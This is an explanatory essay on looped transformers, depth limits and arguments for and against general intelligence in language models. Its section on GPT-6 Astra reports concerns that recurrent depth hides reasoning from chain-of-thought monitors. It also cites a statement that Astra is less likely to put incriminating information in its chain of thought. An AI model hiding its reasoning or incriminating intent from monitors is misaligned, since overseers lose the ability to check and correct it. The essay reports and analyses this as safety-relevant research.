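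Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters that loops a block of four layers between separate entry and exit layers. The block receives the processed input again on every loop, so its changing state does not have to preserve the question. The number of loops varied at random during training, so a user can choose how many to run after training. To save computation, they used at most the last eight loops to adjust the weights.

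The Ouro models, which Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues published later that year, loop the entire stack of layers. Their training rewards a good prediction after every loop, not only the last, and the models learn to estimate when they can stop looping. Huginn and Ouro often match much larger ordinary models, but each loop adds to the computation needed for training.

Later models have tended to use few loops. Raschka describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice, for an effective depth of 44.

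### What one extra loop is worth

If a second run of a block were as useful as a second block with its own weights, looping would save memory at no loss. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how far it falls short. They trained 116 models of various sizes whose blocks ran once, twice, four times or eight times. The effective depth was always 20 layers, so more loops meant fewer stored layers. They then fitted one formula for the loss to all the results:

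L = E + A · (N_once + r^φ · N_rec)^(−α) + B · D^(−β)

N_once is the number of parameters that the model uses once per token, N_rec the number in the shared block, r the number of loops and D the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The exponent φ (phi) measures how much looping a block helps compared with adding separate blocks. At φ = 1, running a block r times is as good as having r separate blocks, while at φ = 0 the extra runs are useless.

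The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% interval from 0.41 to 0.53. We can use it to convert each design into an equivalent number of ordinary layers, leaving out the small component that feeds the input back in:

| Loops | Layers in the shared block | Layers stored | Layers run | Equivalent ordinary layers | Added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 | none |
| 2 | 8 | 12 | 20 | 15.0 | 0.03–0.06 |
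| 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 | 11.6 | 0.05–0.08 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 9.2 | 0.09–0.12 |

With four loops, for instance, the shared block counts as 4^0.46 ≈ 1.9 blocks, or 7.6 layers, to which we add the four entry and exit layers. When the loss rises by 0.05, the probability the model gives the correct next token falls by about 5%, as a geometric average. In Schwethelm and colleagues' example, a looped model with 410 million parameters performs like an ordinary one with 580 million but takes as much compute to train as one with a billion.

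So looping improves a model of fixed size, but an ordinary model performs better with the same computation if there is enough memory to store it. The gap was about the same, 0.061, in a test with four loops and roughly 20 times the computation of the largest models in the fit.

The exponent also depends on the design. Adding parallel residual streams between loops raised it to 0.65. Sending the training signal through only the later loops, much as Huginn's training does, lowered it to 0.38. Although this made each loop less useful, the loss still fell because the method freed compute for training on more data.

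### Better at reasoning than at recall

As with ordinary depth, looping could improve reasoning without improving the overall loss. *Looped Transformers*, a 2026 survey by Le, Doan and colleagues, describes a comparison by Nikunj Saunshi and colleagues of a 12-layer block run twice with an ordinary 24-layer model, both trained on 250 billion tokens. The looped model was worse at predicting text but averaged 34.3% on mathematical word problems, against 29.3% for the ordinary model.

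Huang and colleagues compared their looped model with two ordinary models, one with 28 layers and one with 112. The last column of this table shows how much of the gap between the ordinary models the looped model closed.

| Test | 28 layers | Looped, 112 in sequence | 112 layers | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 29.1% | 62.0% | 64.2% | 94% |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 31.0% | 39.0% | 40.9% | 81% |
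| MATH500 (competition problems) | 12.8% | 32.8% | 47.6% | 57% |
| MMLU (knowledge in many subjects) | 39.9% | 47.3% | 54.9% | 49% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 25.2% | 28.6% | 38.8% | 25% |

We would expect this pattern if storing facts requires weights and reasoning requires steps. A loop adds steps but no weights, so it helps least on TriviaQA, which mainly tests recall. The 112-layer model was still ahead on all five tests, by a wide margin on competition problems.

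Huang and colleagues also built larger versions as mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward weights in a layer. At this size, the looped model beat the 112-layer model on GSM8K and DROP and matched it on MATH500, with a quarter of the stored parameters.

The position of the loop makes a large difference. A model that ran all 28 layers four times, like Ouro, also had 112 layers in sequence but scored only 20.8% on MATH500. One possible reason is that separate entry and exit layers can specialise in reading the input and choosing words, leaving the steps in between to the shared block. Feeding the input back in at every loop helped with programming and with tasks that depend on instructions, but lowered the MATH500 score from 32.8% to 29.2%.

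Schwethelm and colleagues, by contrast, found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models on word problems and simple reasoning tasks, though their models were small and may have been too weak at these tasks to show one. Overall, there is good evidence that looped models reason better than ordinary models of the same size, but mixed evidence that they reason better than ordinary models of the same depth. Compared with equally deep models, their main benefit is that they use fewer parameters.

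Looping has one clear advantage for chaining stored facts, because the layers that hold the second fact run again after the model has identified the bridge entity. An eight-layer model learned to chain facts once its top four layers shared the weights of its bottom four, which in effect made it a four-layer block run twice.

### Following a cycle hop by hop

If a model runs the same block eight times, it might be carrying out eight steps of a procedure, or it might just be working like a deeper stack of layers, but with fewer weights. To find out which, *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to follow links around a cycle of 16 numbers. The prompt lists the links in shuffled order, then gives a starting number and a number of hops. If the links lead from 3 to 11, then to 6, 2 and 9, the answer for four hops from 3 is 9.

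The looped model ran a block of four layers eight times, while the ordinary model had 32 separate layers and eight times as many parameters. The researchers trained each model from five random starting points and counted the runs that mastered every distance from 1 to 15 hops.

| Learning rate | Looped model | Ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
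| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The ordinary model can therefore represent a solution, but it learns one under fewer conditions than the looped model does. Weight sharing may not be the only reason, because the looped model's sublayers also initially output zero, which can make training more stable. On a longer cycle of 32 numbers, the looped model learned the first six hops in one of three runs and at most one hop in the others. The ordinary model never learned more than one.

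The two models also solved the task differently. Sesodia and colleagues used probes to find the layer at which each number on the path became readable. In the looped model, the numbers became readable one after another, a few layers apart, although training had rewarded only the final answer. In the ordinary model, on four-hop paths, the probes could not read any number after the starting one in the first 25 layers. The whole path then became readable within about five more layers.

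The amount of reasoning done in each loop varied between models. On paths of eight hops, the model with eight loops made roughly one hop per loop. A model with four loops of eight layers made several hops per loop. In most runs, a model with 16 loops of two layers also made about one hop per loop, so it finished before its last loops.

To check that the looped model used these intermediate states, the researchers replaced the state at the end of the prompt with one from a run that had started at a different number on the same cycle. The model then finished that run's path and gave that run's answer. In two of the three trained models, this worked every time if the swap came after the second loop. In the third, it worked every time only if the swap came after the sixth.

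A stricter version copied the state from a prompt with a different cycle. If the state held only the current number, the model should have continued from there along the new links. Only one of five models did so, which suggests the states usually held more than the current number.

These models had at most 26 million parameters and were trained on one artificial task. An earlier study of Huginn, which was trained on ordinary text, found little sign of a chain of steps that advances with each loop. Sesodia and colleagues point out that this study used no probes, and that Huginn, unlike their models, was trained with a varying number of loops. They do not claim that such orderly steps form when the task lacks a correct intermediate result at every hop.

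### Running more loops than in training

Running a looped model for extra loops often reduces its accuracy, although in principle anyone can run it for longer on harder problems. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that the accuracy of Ouro-1.4B on GSM8K rose to a peak, then fell to about 20% below it by eight loops.

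The cause was studied in one-layer models that learned to add four-digit numbers in four loops. With the usual pre-normalisation, each loop adds to the residual stream without rescaling it, so the stream keeps growing and the exit step eventually receives states unlike any from training. Rescaling the stream itself keeps it within bounds, but it then settles into a state that gives wrong answers. Separate entry and exit layers made little difference, while varying the number of loops during training helped considerably in some designs.

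They argue that a good looped model should approach a fixed point, a state that another loop leaves unchanged and that contains the right answer. Near a fixed point h*, one more loop turns a small error e into roughly J·e, where J is the Jacobian of the shared block at h*. Whether errors die out depends on the spectral radius of J, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. In the simplest case, a radius of 0.9 shrinks an error to 35% of its original size after 10 loops and to 0.5% after 50. A radius of 1.1 makes the error 2.6 times as large after 10 loops and 117 times as large after 50.

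Yang and colleagues therefore penalized the spectral radius during training. Accuracy on GSM8K then fell by about 8% from its peak instead of 20%, and the peak was about 4% higher. On the addition task, extra loops no longer did harm.

This makes extra loops safer, but it does not by itself make longer reasoning possible, because further loops do nothing once the state has stopped changing. To solve longer problems than those in training, a model would have to keep making progress and settle only once it reaches the answer. The addition task does not require this because it always has four digits.

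### Why a fixed number of loops is still fixed depth

A model that always runs 112 layers per token has a depth of 112, whether it stores 112 layers or 28. The TC0 bound applies to both, because a circuit can contain a separate copy of the block for every loop. The bound still applies if the model can stop early, as long as there is a maximum number of loops.

Looping can add more if the number of loops grows with the problem. The constructions that combine permutations in pairs use similar layers in each round, so they suit a loop well, and a number of loops proportional to log n is enough for a list of n permutations. If the number of loops grows in proportion to n, the model can perform as many sequential steps as a written chain of that length.

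A looped transformer may still lack working space, because it keeps updating the same positions, while a written chain of thought adds a new one with every token. Saunshi and colleagues proved that a looped transformer can reproduce m written steps in m loops, but Le and colleagues note that the construction also adds m token positions, a wider hidden state and more attention heads.

*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* contrasts looped transformers with classic recurrent networks, whose hidden state can carry a computation through a whole text. In the usual looped design, each loop at a token reads only what the same loop computed at earlier tokens, which limits the number of steps that can lead to any state. A designer could remove this limit by letting the first loop at a new token read the results of the last loop at earlier tokens. Steps that the model doesn't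 write out could then accumulate from token to token, as they do in a recurrent network.

### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the model uses recurrent depth. The source was an anonymous person with knowledge of Astra's development, according to *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026). The report alarmed safety researchers because companies read chains of thought to check what their models are doing, and a chain of thought shows less of a model's work when more of it happens between written tokens.

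Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that Astra's depth is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He neither confirmed nor denied that Astra loops its layers. When Hashim asked for details, OpenAI referred back to that post. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping. That would amount to a confirmation, but Kahn is paraphrasing, and Pachocki's post does not mention loops.

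OpenAI has confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Neither the overview nor the system card's description of Astra's training mentions recurrent depth.

The decline is therefore poor evidence that Astra loops its layers. *Astra* (Reece, 2026) quotes Pachocki as writing that monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to the models' greater intelligence. Both work for the company, and outsiders cannot test either explanation without knowing the architecture.

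We can infer more about Astra's possible reasoning from Pachocki's figure than from the word "looped". OpenAI did not disclose the number of layers when it released GPT-4. If GPT-4 has about 100, the number Vegesna and Dahal give for frontier models, Astra runs at most about 200 layers in sequence for each token. It could do this with 200 separate layers, or with 20 entry and exit layers and a block of 60 that runs three times. Either way, its depth is fixed, and it still needs written steps for long calculations.

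Doubling the depth would allow up to twice as many lookups in a row. Subramani's rough estimates for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with such an increase. But ordinary models leave much of their depth unused for reasoning, so better training could have produced the same gain without extra layers or loops.

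## Do the limits of a layer stack rule out general intelligence?

A model with twice as many layers as GPT-4 would still take a fixed number of steps for each token. Several authors argue from this or related limits that a stack of layers cannot become generally intelligent. The theorems and experiments they rely on concern single passes and particular tasks, so a conclusion about general intelligence needs further premises. An author has to show that a limit on one pass also applies to a whole system that writes notes and runs programs, that a result for inputs of unlimited length applies to the inputs that occur in practice, that a worst-case result applies to typical cases, or that a limit of models as companies train them today is a limit of the architecture. Most of the arguments go wrong at one of these steps.

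### An argument from 1988

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the classic argument of this kind in 1988, long before the transformer. They began by observing that thought is systematic. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They explained this by supposing that the mind combines symbols into thoughts by rules, much as we combine words into sentences. A neural network seems to have no such symbols, only numbers that vary continuously.

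Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, summarise the argument as a dilemma. Either networks cannot account for the systematic character of thought, or they can do so only by implementing a symbol system, in which case they explain nothing new about the mind. The second possibility matters to psychologists, but it is no objection to artificial intelligence, because a network that implemented a symbol system would have the ability in dispute. The case against networks therefore depends on the first.

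Paul Smolensky developed the main connectionist reply, which is that vectors can have parts without containing separate symbols. To represent "John loves Mary", a network can combine the vector for "John" with one for the role of lover, combine the vector for "Mary" with one for the role of loved, and add the two results. Swapping the names gives a different sum, and later processing can recover who loves whom from either sum.

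Experiments can test whether networks learn anything of the sort. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test in which a model turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The test commands combine familiar words in new ways. Early networks did far worse on these than on the commands they had trained on, as Fodor and Pylyshyn would have expected. Later transformers scored from good to perfect, some with small changes to the architecture and others with more varied training data. In 2023 Lake and Baroni trained a standard transformer on a stream of related artificial tasks, and it handled new combinations about as accurately as people do and made similar errors.

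So the early failures were at least partly due to how the networks were trained. Millière and Buckner call the evidence tentative, because the tests are artificial and good performance does not show whether a network has learned to implement symbols. Still, one network that generalises systematically would be enough to refute the argument that networks cannot.

### The same computation for every token

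Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, has an objection that concerns the layers more directly. According to *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI*, a summary of one of his talks, AI systems work equally long on easy and hard problems, although they should work longer on the hard ones. Applied to language models, the argument goes:

1. A model does the same amount of computation for every token.
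2. Hard problems take more computation than easy ones.
3. So a model cannot give a hard problem the computation it needs.

The first premise is nearly true of an ordinary transformer, although attention takes a little more computation as the text gets longer. The second premise is hard to deny. The conclusion follows only if the model has to answer within a fixed number of tokens.

A model that does the same amount of computation for each token can still do more computation on a harder problem by writing more tokens before it answers. Suppose a model with 100 layers is asked whether 91 is prime, and then whether a twelve-digit number is prime. If it must reply at once with "yes" or "no", it gets 100 layers in sequence for each question. If it can write first, it can write 20 tokens for 91 and 5,000 for the longer number, which gives it 2,000 layers in sequence for the first question and 500,000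 for the second.

The length of a model's output still has to suit the problem, and in *The Illusion of Thinking* the output got shorter as the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the models failed. The models used their computation poorly, but this doesn't show that they couldn't have used more.

LeCun has other reasons for doubt. In a 2024 interview, he named four capacities he considers essential to intelligence, which *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* lists as understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. His later case against language models rests largely on data. In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, he points out that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data through the eyes as the largest models get from text, and concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence.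 He says in The Decoder that predicting video pixel by pixel won't solve the problem, because nobody can represent everything that might happen next, and he wants new architectures that don't try to represent it all.

This is a serious argument, but it concerns what a model learns from and what it has to predict rather than the layer structure. If LeCun is right, adding layers to a model trained only on text won't give it an understanding of the physical world. But a transformer can also take images and video as input, and it doesn't follow that a stack of layers trained in some other way would lack that understanding.

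### No path back down the stack

A more careful architectural argument comes from three researchers at Google DeepMind, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*. It concerns state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date picture of a situation as it changes:

1. To track a situation, a system has to compute each new state from the previous one and the latest input: sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ).
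2. In a transformer, information moves up the stack and across to later tokens, but never down. A state that depends on the previous state must therefore appear in a higher layer.
3. The stack has a top, so after enough updates there is no layer left for the next state.
4. Even before that, the lower layers at later tokens cannot read anything that the model worked out higher up.

They conclude that models need recurrence, meaning connections that carry a state forward from token to token. Looping the layers a fixed number of times only postpones the problem. They do not conclude that transformers rule out general intelligence. Stal comes closer to that in *On the limits of large language models*, arguing that one-way flow prevents the feedback between higher and lower levels that is typical of human thought. But an ordinary language model has one feedback path, because each token it writes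 returns to the first layer. Each token carries little information, but the model can send back as many tokens as it has room to write.

The fourth premise describes something that does happen. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a story about a man who takes the day off work, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, the model gave advice for a river bank, but when asked next whether he would find a cash machine there, it said this was highly likely. An earlier study of Gemma 2 9B, by Michael Lepori and colleagues, suggests how this happens. In the lower layers, the vector for "bank" mixed both meanings, and the model resolved it to the river meaning only in higher layers. At later tokens, the lower layers could therefore link "bank" with "ATM" before the correction reached them.

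Yet in this case the model's first answer contained the words "river bank". The model could attend to those words from its first layer on when processing later tokens, so a lack of depth can't be the whole explanation. Mozer and colleagues also note that newer and stronger models make this mistake much less often.

Their other example is a guessing game in which Gemini 3 had to think of a number between 1 and 100 and respond to guesses. It answered "lower" to 60 and to 41, but "higher" to 70. It had already placed the number below 41, so the answer to 70 had to be "lower". Attention can compare a new guess with all the earlier ones at once, so the model doesn't need to update the range of possible numbers step by step, even though the game looks like state tracking. A few layers are enough, however long the game lasts. In a second game, the model chose 42 in its written reasoning and then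 answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. Finding a number in the text and comparing it with another takes very little depth. Both games show that the model used its layers badly.

The third premise applies only if the updates allow no shortcuts, and many do allow them. A model can often combine updates in pairs, as with the permutations earlier. If a story has two people moving from room to room, the model can track each one separately. Often it does not need to keep a state at all, because it can look back to where the text last mentioned something. Mozer and colleagues accept all this, and also that written reasoning extends what a model can track, but they object that such reasoning is wasteful. Talking yourself through a calculus problem is normal, they write, but it would be odd to need to keep reminding yourself how two characters in a novel are related.

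That is a good argument for a different architecture, which some models, such as Kimi-K3, already have. It is a weaker argument about what transformers can achieve, since a wasteful method may still work.

### Transformers as universal circuits

The most ambitious negative claim appears in a title. In 2023 Chen, Liang and Lin, in *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners*, compared a language model with a universal circuit. Such a circuit takes in a description of some other circuit together with an input, and outputs whatever the other circuit would have output. In the comparison, the prompt is the description. Their reasoning is roughly this:

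1. A general learner should be able to carry out whatever procedure a prompt describes.
2. A transformer whose size is polynomial in n cannot perform every basic operator on inputs whose length is a power of log n.
3. With constant depth and logarithmic precision, it also cannot faithfully execute prompts of complexity n.
4. So transformers are not general learners.

The second premise is very demanding. Suppose n is 1,024, so that inputs of (log₂ n)² bits have 100 bits. A function that answers yes or no to every 100-bit string is a table with 2¹⁰⁰ rows, about 10³⁰, and each row can have either answer. If the basic operators include all such functions, specifying one of them generally takes about 10³⁰ bits, far more than the prompt and the weights contain together. This limit comes from the number of possible functions and has nothing to do with layers. A human brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses,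 so no person could perform all these functions either. That doesn't mean people are not general learners, because almost all of the functions are random tables with no pattern to learn.

The third premise does depend on depth and is close to the TC0 bound, but it holds only for one pass. An ordinary computer can evaluate a circuit from its description in polynomial time, so the theorems on chain of thought imply that a transformer can too if it may write polynomially many tokens. The step from "cannot execute this prompt in one pass" to "not a general learner" ignores the tokens the model can write before it answers.

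Chen, Liang and Lin also prove that a constant-depth transformer can memorise a polynomial number of cases. They suggest that this partly explains why language models do so well in practice despite the limits. This explanation is testable, because a model that depends on memorised cases should fail at problems nobody has solved before.

### "It only multiplies matrices"

Many critics argue from a description of how the model works, not from a theorem. In Live Science's *Not how you build a digital mind*, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute calls step-by-step answers a trick, "still just next‑token prediction dressed up as a chain of thought". Stal writes that training on next-token prediction produces sophisticated pattern matching instead of comprehension. Others say a model cannot reason because it only multiplies matrices.

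Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, which is to deny that a system has some capacity just because we can describe its workings in simpler terms. A piano is a set of hammers that strike strings, yet it produces harmony. If this inference were valid, brains could not think, because they consist of cells that fire. The inference becomes valid only with the further premise that nothing fitting the simple description can have the capacity.

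A transformer applies softmax, ReLU and normalisation between its matrix multiplications, so its layers can't be collapsed into a single matrix. If it only multiplied its input by one fixed matrix after another, a single matrix could replace the whole stack. A hundred layers would then be no better than one, and the model couldn't compute whether exactly one of two bits is 1. That would prove a severe limit, but the proof doesn't apply to actual transformers.

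A critic who accepts all this can still cite the TC0 bound, which is the kind of further premise the argument needs, although it covers only a single pass. Showing that an argument against reasoning is bad also does not show that a model reasons, and neither do good answers by themselves. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up prewritten replies to everything anyone might say. Most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent, however well it talked. Language models do memorise a lot of text, so it is fair to ask how they arrive at an answer, and settling that question takes evidence about trained models.

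Peiyang Song, who co-wrote the survey of reasoning failures behind the Live Science article, avoids the fallacy. He expects that scaling alone will not fix every failure, and that human-level reasoning may require changes to the architecture, more robust training or better models of the world. This is a prediction about what developers will find, and further results could support or weaken it. It is a much weaker claim than Nanni's in the same article, that transformers have reached their limits.

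### Would the arguments disqualify people?

People can also take only a limited number of steps when they have to answer at once. In 1982 Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that neurons work in milliseconds, so someone who recognises a picture in half a second has time for only about a hundred neural steps in a row. That is close to the number of layers in a large language model, though the match means little because a neuron's step and a layer are very different. Still, the human case shows that a small fixed number of steps per response is compatible with intelligence in a creature that can also think for longer.

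People take longer on harder problems and write things down. Alan Turing based his 1936 definition of computation on a person calculating on squared paper. Without the paper, that person is a finite machine that gets stuck on long multiplications, but no one concludes that people cannot do arithmetic. Counting the paper as part of a person's ability while excluding a model's written steps is a double standard. We can still ask what either can do unaided, as long as we ask the same question of both.

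If general intelligence required the right answer on every input, the standard used in worst-case theorems, people would not qualify, because everyone makes mistakes. People also track state imperfectly. Mozer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can keep track of how likely every possible state of the world is. People instead consider a few samples, think of typical cases or build one concrete picture that fits what they know.

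People have one advantage in this comparison. Someone who follows five objects through a series of swaps only has to remember the current arrangement and update it. This works for a list of any length, at least for a person who never loses concentration, because the brain can feed its last state into the next step without writing anything down. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a transformer with a fixed depth can't do this for lists of any length in a single pass. It can also continue indefinitely if it writes out the arrangements, so it is much harder to find a difference between people and transformers when both can write down their intermediate steps.

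### The mathematical record of 2026

Research mathematics is a hard test for these arguments because a new proof is long, cannot have gaps and cannot be copied from the training text. In the autumn of 2026, systems built on language models settled several of the best-known open problems.

On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to a problem about the equations of fluid flow. The proof shows that a fluid starting at rest, under a smooth force, can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the same day that the problem was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger version of the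 result, which Williams (2026) describes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on 26 October, covers the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models proved the conjecture. This result implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension.

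A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Alpöge proved it together with Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the right statement and that several independent checkers accept it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check, which compiled all 175,187 files and found no errors.

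The Navier–Stokes work shows that the computation per token does little to limit a whole system. About 10,000 agents, each a running copy of the model, worked in parallel for 88 hours and wrote about 130 billion tokens, an average of 13 million each. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send one another messages. OpenAI has not said how many layers the model has, but if it has 100, each agent ran an average of 1.3 billion layers in sequence.

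Checking also helps explain how systems that make errors can produce very long proofs without any. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right nine times out of ten. The chance of getting them all right without checking is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵. If a checker catches every mistake and the model retries each failed step, it needs about 1,111 attempts on average. This assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which is often false for the hardest steps. A system can also repair a bad step, and most problems have many acceptable solutions. These two facts answer another of LeCun's points in *What does Yann LeCun think about AGI*, that a model will almost always go wrong because only one of exponentially many continuations is correct.

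These results are strong evidence that such systems do not succeed by recalling stored cases, and that their layers do not prevent them from handling long, unfamiliar chains of reasoning. They are weaker evidence about the plain transformer, because the companies have not published the models' architectures, which may include recurrent layers or loops.

People also contributed, in varying amounts. OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents to the most promising one and passed useful ideas between groups. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays the journalist Konstantin Kakaes's point that an expert, Alpöge, guided Claude over months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof is therefore poor evidence of what Claude can do alone, but the October results show that expert guidance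 is often unnecessary.

Mathematics is also only one field, so success in it does not establish general intelligence if that means breadth. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, argues that AI has advanced most in coding, mathematics and weather forecasting because these fields have plentiful data, quick feedback and clear right and wrong answers. Cancer research requires experiments on living things that can take years, and no amount of intelligence removes the wait. But these limits come from the world, and they would slow a human researcher or any other architecture just as much.

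One of OpenAI's October results shows that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This conjecture holds, roughly, that the hardest cases of a standard kind of logic puzzle take exponentially long to solve, and theorists had based many conditional results on it. The result does not affect the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ, but it makes the general expectation of complexity theorists seem a less secure basis for a claim about what transformers can never do in one pass.

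### What the critics can still claim

The most directly supported claim is that language models are unreliable at tracking a long series of changes without tools. The models Guo and colleagues tested often failed within a few dozen swaps, even when they wrote out their reasoning. But those models are older than GPT-6 Astra. Far smaller transformers also did well on an easier version of the task after training on the right written steps, so the weakness probably comes more from training than from depth. It still matters to anyone who uses a model for long procedures and can't check the result.

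People make some inferences without noticing, such as settling on the meaning of a word and sticking to it. Mozer and colleagues argue that a model has to complete these within its layers or work through them in text. Stronger models make fewer errors in these inferences, but the work remains, and it grows with the length of a conversation.

The other surviving objection concerns learning. Stal argues that a model's weights cannot adapt to new concepts without retraining, whereas a brain keeps changing its connections. Millière and Buckner explain that the weights do stay fixed after training and most models have no long-term memory that they can edit, but models can still adapt to what is in the prompt. During the Navier–Stokes effort, for example, a group of agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then put that solution into the other agents' prompts, so they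 could use a result that was not in any training text.

A model retains what it learns this way only while the text is in its context. It can save notes and reread them, but a person who practises a skill for a year gains more than notes. This is a serious gap under Chollet's definition of intelligence, which is based on how efficiently a system acquires new skills. It is less serious for reasoning itself. Henry Molaison lost nearly all ability to form lasting memories of events after brain surgery in 1953, yet he still scored above average on intelligence tests.

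The weights in a stack of layers don't have to stay fixed, either. Developers freeze them because continued training is expensive and can damage what a model has already learned. Partway through the Navier–Stokes effort, OpenAI switched its agents to a further-trained version of the model. As far as OpenAI has said, that version had not learned from the agents' work the way a mathematician learns from a week on a problem, but the layers would have allowed that kind of learning.

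## Does the structure, or what is found inside it, show general intelligence?

Refuting the arguments against general intelligence in transformers does not show that transformers have it. Some people argue that they do based on the architecture, and others based on what researchers have found inside trained models or on high test scores, but these arguments also need extra premises.

### What a universal machine still has to learn

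One argument uses the theorem that a transformer can run any computer program if it may write unlimited tokens:

1. With suitable weights, a transformer can run any program.
2. Some program would be generally intelligent.
3. So, with suitable weights, a transformer would be generally intelligent.

Nobody has proved the second premise, but many researchers accept it, and the conclusion follows. The trouble is that it holds equally for much simpler machines. Rule 110, for example, is a row of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

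| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New value of the cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110's eight entries can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting row. If an intelligent program exists, Rule 110 can run it, but someone would first have to find the starting row that encodes it. A transformer similarly needs the right weights, since the same layers produce gibberish when the weights are random. Cook's theorem gives no reason to expect that training finds those weights.

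Turing completeness also doesn't depend on speed. A machine with two counters that can only add 1, subtract 1 and check for zero is Turing-complete, but it needs up to about 10³⁰ steps to count to a 100-bit number. The theorem is a good answer to the claim that no transformer could ever run a certain program, but it isn't evidence that a particular model has learned to run it.

### Is attention the essential ingredient?

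Natalie Wolchover's Quanta Magazine column *Is ‘Attention’ the Essence of Intelligence?* (2026) raises the more specific possibility named in its title. It begins with Dzmitry Bahdanau, who in 2014 was a 23-year-old intern in Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal, working on English-to-French translation. Translation networks of the time compressed the whole sentence into one vector. Bahdanau's version could look back at the English words while it wrote each French one, and this kind of lookup later became the transformer's central operation.

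The name "attention" may lead readers to connect this operation with human attention. IAI's *For both consciousness and AI, attention is all you need* argues that selective attention allows a brain to be intelligent with limited size and energy. The human brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses 20% of its energy, and the visual system focuses on less than one in a million details at a time. Without this selection, the essay argues, an equally intelligent brain would have to be the size of a house.

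A transformer doesn't get this saving. For a text of 1,000 tokens, a standard attention head computes a score for each of 500,500 pairs of positions before it takes a weighted average. The essay may be right about brains, but its argument doesn't apply to an operation that compares every pair of positions.

Attention can also be computed with more than one formula. Softmax weights always sum to one, so a head has to put weight on some token even when no earlier token is relevant. *Everything in its right place* (Arola-Fernández, Khadraoui and Arenas, 2026) derives a different form of attention from the physics of synchronised oscillators. Each earlier token is an oscillator, and the current token is a receiver that locks on to those that match it. If the match is too weak, the receiver does not lock on, and the weights sum to less than one. Networks trained with this version learned to select,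 abstain and count. Anyone who thinks attention is essential to intelligence therefore has to specify which form of attention they mean.

Attention is not sufficient for general reasoning, since GPT-2 had it in 2019 and could hardly reason. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the puzzle benchmark of that name, language models then improved for years through more data and computation, without further changes to the architecture.

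It is harder to determine whether attention is necessary. In *Attention Is Not What You Need*, Chong (2025) replaced it with a geometric way of combining nearby tokens in models of 13 to 18 million parameters. Their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was within 10–15% of the perplexity of transformers of the same size. On a test of logical inference between sentences, Chong's method scored 85.4% and a transformer component scored 85.1%. But both components were built on DistilBERT, which is a transformer, so both models in that test still used attention.

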